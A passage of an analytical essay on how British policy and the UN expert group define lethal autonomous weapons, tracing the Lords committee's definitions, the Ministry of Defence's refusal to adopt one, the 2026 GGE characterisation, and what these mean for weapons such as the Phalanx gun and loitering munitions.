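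The committee proposed two definitions, which the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) reproduces. Once somebody has switched them on, "fully" autonomous systems "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" even if no operator intervenes again. "Partially" autonomous systems have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions". The committee's examples of these were identification, classification, interception and engagement.

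In automatic mode, the Phalanx naval gun appears to be fully autonomous. The crew's ability to stop it doesn't matter, because the test is whether the gun needs an operator. The definition also says "can", so on a literal reading the gun is fully autonomous even when the crew is operating it by hand, because it still has the capability to work without them.

The phrase "lethal force" makes this less certain, since the missiles Phalanx shoots at have nobody in them. If force is lethal whenever it could kill somebody, Phalanx qualifies, because it can also fire at aircraft. If the phrase means force directed at people, Phalanx is only partially autonomous when it defends a ship against missiles.

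The loitering munition that searches a district for radars is fully autonomous, though the same doubt about lethal force applies. As under the American definition, the answer changes if its crew sent it to attack a radar they had already located. It is then partially autonomous, because it still has to recognise the radar and guide itself there.

Having two categories avoids an all-or-nothing choice. Unlike the old British doctrine, the committee's wording covers both weapons, regardless of how the doubt about lethal force is resolved. It also defines "fully autonomous" in a way that outsiders could check against the weapons Britain owns.

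The partial category is much vaguer because it has no lower limit. It could include a system that only labels radar contacts as aircraft or missiles and leaves every other decision to the crew. Read strictly, it also includes every fully autonomous weapon, since those have autonomy in the same functions.

Neither category matches the weapons that the Red Cross wanted to prohibit. Phalanx and a drone that hunts people could both be fully autonomous in the committee's sense, but Hinds would have banned only the drone. The committee wanted an international agreement to prohibit systems that could not comply with humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, rather than all fully autonomous weapons.

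### The government's refusal and the debate of April 2024

The Ministry of Defence published its response in February 2024 as Command Paper CP 1023. The ministry said it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt an official or operative definition "at this time". The Lords debated the report and the response on 19 April. According to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, Lord Lisvane gave the government "two cheers", mainly for its commitments on human control, training and transparency, but said there appeared to be no movement on the definition.

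The ministry did not repeat the three arguments from its written evidence when it explained the refusal, but the peers discussed them anyway. Lord Browne ridiculed the idea that the terms had acquired a meaning beyond the literal one. He said that making policy without even provisional words for its subject was like making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy".

The ministry's concern about connotations was reasonable. Cartlidge had told the committee that the public pictures a heavily armed robot "rampaging with no control", and a minister who says Britain has autonomous weapons may seem to be admitting to that. But a published definition is the usual way to correct such a misunderstanding. The ministry had also nearly written one in 2022, when it referred to weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". That phrase is close to the committee's description of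 a fully autonomous weapon, although it does not use the term.

Lord Lisvane thought it possible to write a "future-proofed" definition. In an interview with Naval Technology, he added that states would also need to agree on how to amend a definition if something unforeseen appeared. Lord Browne said that even a provisional definition would be useful because it would show what the government currently thought. Earl Attlee, a Conservative, sided with the ministry, arguing that a definition might exclude developments nobody had anticipated.

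Attlee's objection works best against definitions that name a technology. Hinds had agreed with the government that such definitions would soon become redundant, which is why the Red Cross based its own on what a weapon does. The American definition is also based on function, and it stayed almost unchanged from 2012 to 2023 even though the technology changed a great deal.

Lord Browne responded to the argument that a definition could hinder the talks by citing two of the committee's witnesses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had said the lack of specificity was creating damaging ambiguity between governments. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo had worried that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without ever calling them that. Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, thought the lack of an agreed definition must also make conversations with allies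 and industry harder. She suggested an agreed framework if the government considered a definition unhelpful.

In the response itself, the ministry was more concerned about a ban. It accepted that definitions can help policymaking, but reported "a strong tendency" for people to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty prohibiting certain systems. It called this a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. It did not suggest that the committee wanted such a ban.

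Lord Clement-Jones quoted the United Nations secretary-general, who had called weapons with the power to decide over life and death "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and wanted states to prohibit them. But the campaigners who gave evidence to the committee did not argue that every weapon meeting a definition of autonomous weapons should be illegal. Nolan said that nobody was asking governments to give up missile defences, and Moyes wanted to ban only weapons that people could not meaningfully control and weapons that target people.

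The committee was an unlikely source of pressure for a sweeping ban. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a commentary on the government's response, criticised the committee's members as coming entirely from "the core of the UK's political and security establishment" and called its report "hardly radical". The United States had also maintained a broad definition for more than eleven years while opposing negotiations on new law. Lord Clement-Jones asked the government to explain how such law would threaten British defence interests. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who answered the debate, said he did not have time to answer Clement-Jones's many questions about international law and promised to write.

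The ministry's best argument was about the committee's wording. It said the proposed definitions focused on what a system could do at one point in its life, regardless of the controls people applied at other points. A ban based on them might cover a weapon that its users had prevented from acting autonomously at all. The hand-operated Phalanx shows that the word "can" does create this problem. The ministry could have fixed it by basing the definition on how people use a weapon, so that the Phalanx counted as autonomous only in its automatic mode.

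Minto relied most on the argument about adversaries. He told the Lords that those who "wilfully disregard international law" could use a definition in negotiations to constrain the capabilities and legitimate research of responsible countries. He called the international agreement the committee wanted "a gift to our adversaries".

A definition adopted for British policy would not by itself stop Britain from building anything. Only a treaty could do that, and Britain could refuse to sign one. An adversary could still embarrass ministers by quoting their own definition, which may have been what Minto feared. But Taddeo's point weighs against him, since a state that wants to hide its autonomous weapons also benefits when nobody agrees on what they are.

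Earl Attlee gave a more concrete reason to be wary of a treaty. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and he argued that a country fighting for survival would therefore have to use drones that could choose targets by themselves. This is a serious argument against banning such drones, but it does not help a government decide whether to call them autonomous.

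Minto also argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, so defining them "will not strengthen their lawful use". He thought the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a weapon's life, not "a definition or document". He was right that the law applies whatever a government calls a weapon. But the committee also wanted Parliament to be able to scrutinise British policy, and Lord Browne complained that without a definition he and his colleagues had to make "a series of inferential leaps" to work out what that policy was.

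### The claim to have no fully autonomous weapons

In the same speech, Minto repeated the assurance that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapons systems" and did not intend to develop them. The ministry's September 2023 evidence shows roughly what it meant by the phrase.

Cartlidge told the committee that Phalanx was not fully autonomous because a commanding officer has to decide that the situation justifies switching it on. He said it would be fully autonomous if it "could just choose to come on and engage". Lord Fairfax, a member of the committee, suggested that Phalanx was fully autonomous once switched on. Cartlidge replied that the earlier human involvement meant it only had "elements of autonomy". He said similarly that nobody intervenes when a vehicle sets off an anti-tank mine, but that people designed the mine for a specific purpose. He thought the choice between "autonomous" and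 "automatic" might be a matter of semantics.

The American, Red Cross and committee definitions concern what happens after activation, whereas the ministry was taking into account what people do before it. Lord Fairfax tested this with an example in which a person releases a swarm of small defensive drones, which then decide for themselves how to fight an attacking swarm. Cartlidge thought that their use would arguably be acceptable if designers had set tight limits and the drones were "not fully autonomous". Lord Fairfax replied that in his example they were fully autonomous once released. Lincoln said that he would still consider the whole life cycle and the limits built into the design.

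On this view, hardly any weapon could be fully autonomous, because somebody always designs it and almost always decides when to use it. Lincoln also said that a fully autonomous weapon would be one for which no human was accountable, and that the government had made clear that humans always would be. By that definition, no British weapon can be fully autonomous, whatever it does after launch, because British policy always holds somebody responsible for it. Readers therefore learn very little about a British weapon itself from the statement that it is not fully autonomous.

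It does rule out a gun that switches itself on, and a government can reasonably deny owning something without defining it precisely, provided that people agree on the main examples. Here they did not agree, since the committee's wording appears to make the Phalanx gun fully autonomous, while the minister used it as an example of a weapon that is not. Lord Clement-Jones told the House that the lack of a definition allowed the government to make its claim.

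In its February response, the ministry wrote that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". This suggests that a loitering munition over a city would need closer human control than a ship's gun, but the ministry did not say how much closer.

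## Definitions in the United Nations talks and the British position, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the government kept its definition partly because the GGE in Geneva had not agreed on one. Eight years later, the group agreed on a "working characterisation", but not a legal definition.

In August 2018 the group only compared ways to describe the weapons. In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which do not define the weapons. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to the weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and governments should not anthropomorphise the technology. The old British definition came close to doing so, because it depended on whether a machine understood its commander's purpose.

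### The rolling text

In 2023 the members gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The last phrase left open whether the result would be a treaty or a document without legal force. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented.

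His draft of July 2024 covered any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack a target without further human input, which was almost exactly the American definition. Article 36 welcomed it in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a sign of growing convergence. By December 2025 the draft had grown to cover a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that could identify targets as well as select and engage them, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

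The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the characterisation, in paragraph 25, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has four parts:

- The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so a radar on one vehicle and a launcher on another can form a single system.
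- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The characterisation does not depend on whether the machine learns, understands or intends anything. Three sub-paragraphs qualify it. Sub-paragraph A deals with weapons whose targets people have chosen in advance, B deals with uses that kill nobody, and C allows the characterisation to be revised later.

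### The disputed qualifiers

Delegations were still arguing over individual words when the last session opened on 31 August, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", because it feared that a device for lighting up a battlefield would otherwise count if it happened to hit someone. The chair objected that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he put on record before the adoption that the group had considered but not adopted wording about design or primary function.

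Delegations had already disagreed about lethality at an earlier session, which Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* summarises. Some called it indispensable to any definition, while another replied that non-lethal systems can have lethal effects. In 2026 South Korea and others wanted the phrase "with lethal force". Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived. Russia's delegate complained that international law does not define "lethal force" and suggested "lethal consequences". The chair said he needed the phrase to get consensus.

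The final words, "results in loss of life", are closer to Russia's suggestion. On 31 August the chair had resisted describing a result, since nobody knows before an attack whether it will kill. He addressed this problem on 4 September by recording that "is capable of" applies to everything after it. A weapon that could kill therefore meets the definition even if a particular attack only injures people or destroys equipment, as sub-paragraph B confirms.

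The hardest qualifier to apply is in sub-paragraph A, which excludes a weapon from the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the "specific target" or "specific group of targets". Programming in only a set of potential targets or their characteristics is not enough to exclude it. Bangladesh and several others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each member of the group. Mexico wanted to delete "group of".

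The chair kept his wording but explained that a specific group is one the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The term does not cover a category of targets from which the weapon chooses.

### Phalanx and the loitering munition

The Phalanx gun appears to meet the characterisation. Its radar, computer and gun operate together, and in automatic mode it detects, selects and fires at incoming objects by itself. It can kill, since it can hit a crewed aircraft. The crew's limits on what it may fire at describe potential targets, so they do not exclude it. Because the test is capability, the gun seems to qualify even while the crew is operating it by hand. Czechia had warned against wording that would automatically include air and missile defences, but on the chair's reading a defensive purpose makes no difference.

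The July 2024 text described what a weapon does "after activation", but the final formula omits those words. A government that wanted to leave Phalanx out could therefore argue that the officer's decision to switch the gun on, which Cartlidge had stressed in 2023, counts as an "intervention". This reading would also exempt nearly every other weapon the group had spent three years discussing.

The loitering munition that searches a district for any radar of a certain type is also covered if its warhead could kill the people near the radar. It is not covered if the crew sent it to attack one radar they had already located, or if they had identified a particular air-defence battery and let the munition choose among that battery's radars.

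On this point the chair's explanation is clearer than the American directive, which does not define "specific target group". Under his explanation, all radars of one type would still be a category, however small the area. But he gave it orally, and it is unclear how much weight it would carry in later negotiations.

### Agreement on words

Sari called the characterisation a mixed success because it left important questions open. His main example was "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" during the last week. The chair thought the new phrase conveyed the same meaning in simpler language, but Sari doubted it. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it. It is much less certain whether the two "operate together".

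The problem grows when armies link many sensors and weapons in a network. One sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a launcher fire, and these roles may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which combination was the autonomous weapon. Sari argued that under a capability test, a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to review its legality as they do for new weapons. Before the phrase changed, Australia's delegate had said the text was not meant to cover systems that only supply information to an autonomous weapon.

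Sari's objection concerns borderline cases more than clear ones. Phalanx and the loitering munition count as autonomous weapons under either phrase, because each carries the sensors and software it needs.

Governments disagreed more seriously about what the text was for. Turkey accepted the whole report as a "technical reference" that created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. On the first day of the session, Brazil, speaking for 39 CCW members, had called the June draft a basis for negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. Automated Decision Research reported that over 70 states had taken that view by 4 September.

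Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but called it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What Britain proposed and accepted

The United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, called the rolling text the "best opportunity" for the group to fulfil its mandate and named characterisation as a key issue. Britain wanted to use the text for "further discussions and deliberations". According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn had gone further, asking CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

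On 31 August 2026 the British delegate accepted "operate together" and asked the chair to put "can" back into paragraph 25. The draft on screen at the time described components that operate together "to" engage a target with lethal force, which excluded attacks that kill nobody. Ireland and Russia also wanted "can" restored. The final text uses "is capable of", which meets their request.

This is awkward for the Ministry of Defence, which in 2024 objected to the Lords committee's definitions because they focused on what a system could do, regardless of how people controlled it. Britain has now asked for a test of capability and joined a consensus on one. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since the GGE's text makes an exception for targets that people have chosen and the Lords committee's definitions did not. But the exception doesn't cover the hand-operated Phalanx, the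 kind of case the ministry had in mind.

The British delegate also opposed the phrase "the moment of engagement", which the chair had added to sub-paragraph A. With this addition, a weapon could fall outside the characterisation only if people determined when it would engage as well as its target. The chair proposed this because some delegations worried about weapons that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Ireland pointed out that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon waits.

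Britain replied that nobody determines the precise moment when a mine, a loitering munition or even a guided missile meets its target. It preferred the phrase "circumstances of engagement", which would not "draw in the sorts of munitions that we already see in use". Singapore made a similar point about missiles and torpedoes.

The technical argument is sound, because a missile chasing a moving ship cannot arrive at a time fixed in advance. But the reason Britain gave resembles one it had given the GGE years earlier, when it said that existing highly automated weapons did not belong in the discussion. Both times it was trying to keep weapons already in service out of the category. Britain would have succeeded only partly at best, since a loitering munition that picks its own target within a class is covered whatever the text requires about timing.

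Britain favoured the wording "control and human judgment". Its delegate argued that the law applies to people and that only people exercise judgement, so states must put measures in place to control their systems. The chair later listed a requirement for both control and human judgement among the agreed elements.

Britain was less clear about a treaty. Brazil spoke for 39 states, including France and Germany but not Britain. The week after the adoption, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Britain "warmly" welcomed the report and looked forward to "a new mandate that builds on the results", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing and that members should negotiate a protocol. Britain neither asked for a binding treaty nor ruled one out,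 a milder position than in April 2018, when it rejected negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that its 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

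Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a treaty within a year. Russian objections defeated them in an all-night session that ended shortly before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. The experts will instead keep drafting an instrument until 2028 and will themselves recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to American as well as Russian opposition.

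The outcome is some evidence against the ministry's 2024 argument that people treat any official definition as the start of a ban. Dozens of states tried to build negotiations on the characterisation, so the ministry had read their intentions correctly. But the consensus rule let a few governments stop them, and agreeing on the characterisation in September did not commit any state to a treaty in November. The draft elements also separate defining the weapons from restricting them. Brazil described the elements as prohibiting some of the weapons and regulating others, and France stressed that the characterisation does not determine which weapons states should restrict.

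### British policy at home

The GGE's agreement weakens the reason the government gave in 2018. Because paragraph 25 is provisional, ministers can still say that no legal definition exists, but not that the experts have failed to agree on any description. They could adopt this description for British policy without anyone else's consent. They would probably then have to call Phalanx a lethal autonomous weapon system, and explain how that fits with the assurance, last repeated to the Lords in April 2024, that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons.

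The question matters more as spending grows. Britain's Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Parliament cannot tell from the total for "autonomous systems" alone how much will go to weapons that choose their own targets.

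Cole and Wilkinson also report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented such case in Ukraine. The old British definition required an autonomous system to understand intent, but this drone did not need to do so to kill people without human involvement.

Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the armed forces use AI. Iain Overton, of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raised similar worries about secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards in *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026). In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) he criticised the ministry's plans for autonomous targeting and its failure to record civilian harm.

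A definition would not address all of these criticisms. The ministry could record civilian deaths without deciding which weapons are autonomous, and it could test every military AI system to the same standard. But it would need to specify which weapons select their own targets if it wanted to test them more strictly or had to tell Parliament how many it owned.

Ministers still describe their safeguards in general terms. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked the Foreign Office how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister Uma Kumaran replied that Britain promotes its "safe, legal and ethical" development and use, and listed British work on a United Nations resolution, with NATO, and in an international process on responsible military AI. She mentioned neither a definition nor a treaty (Anderson and Kumaran, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

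In a public petition that opened four days earlier, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, Bailey asks the government to support a binding treaty and ensure meaningful human control over every use of force. Bailey does not ask for a British definition. The petition had 212 signatures that autumn and needs 10,000 before the government has to respond.
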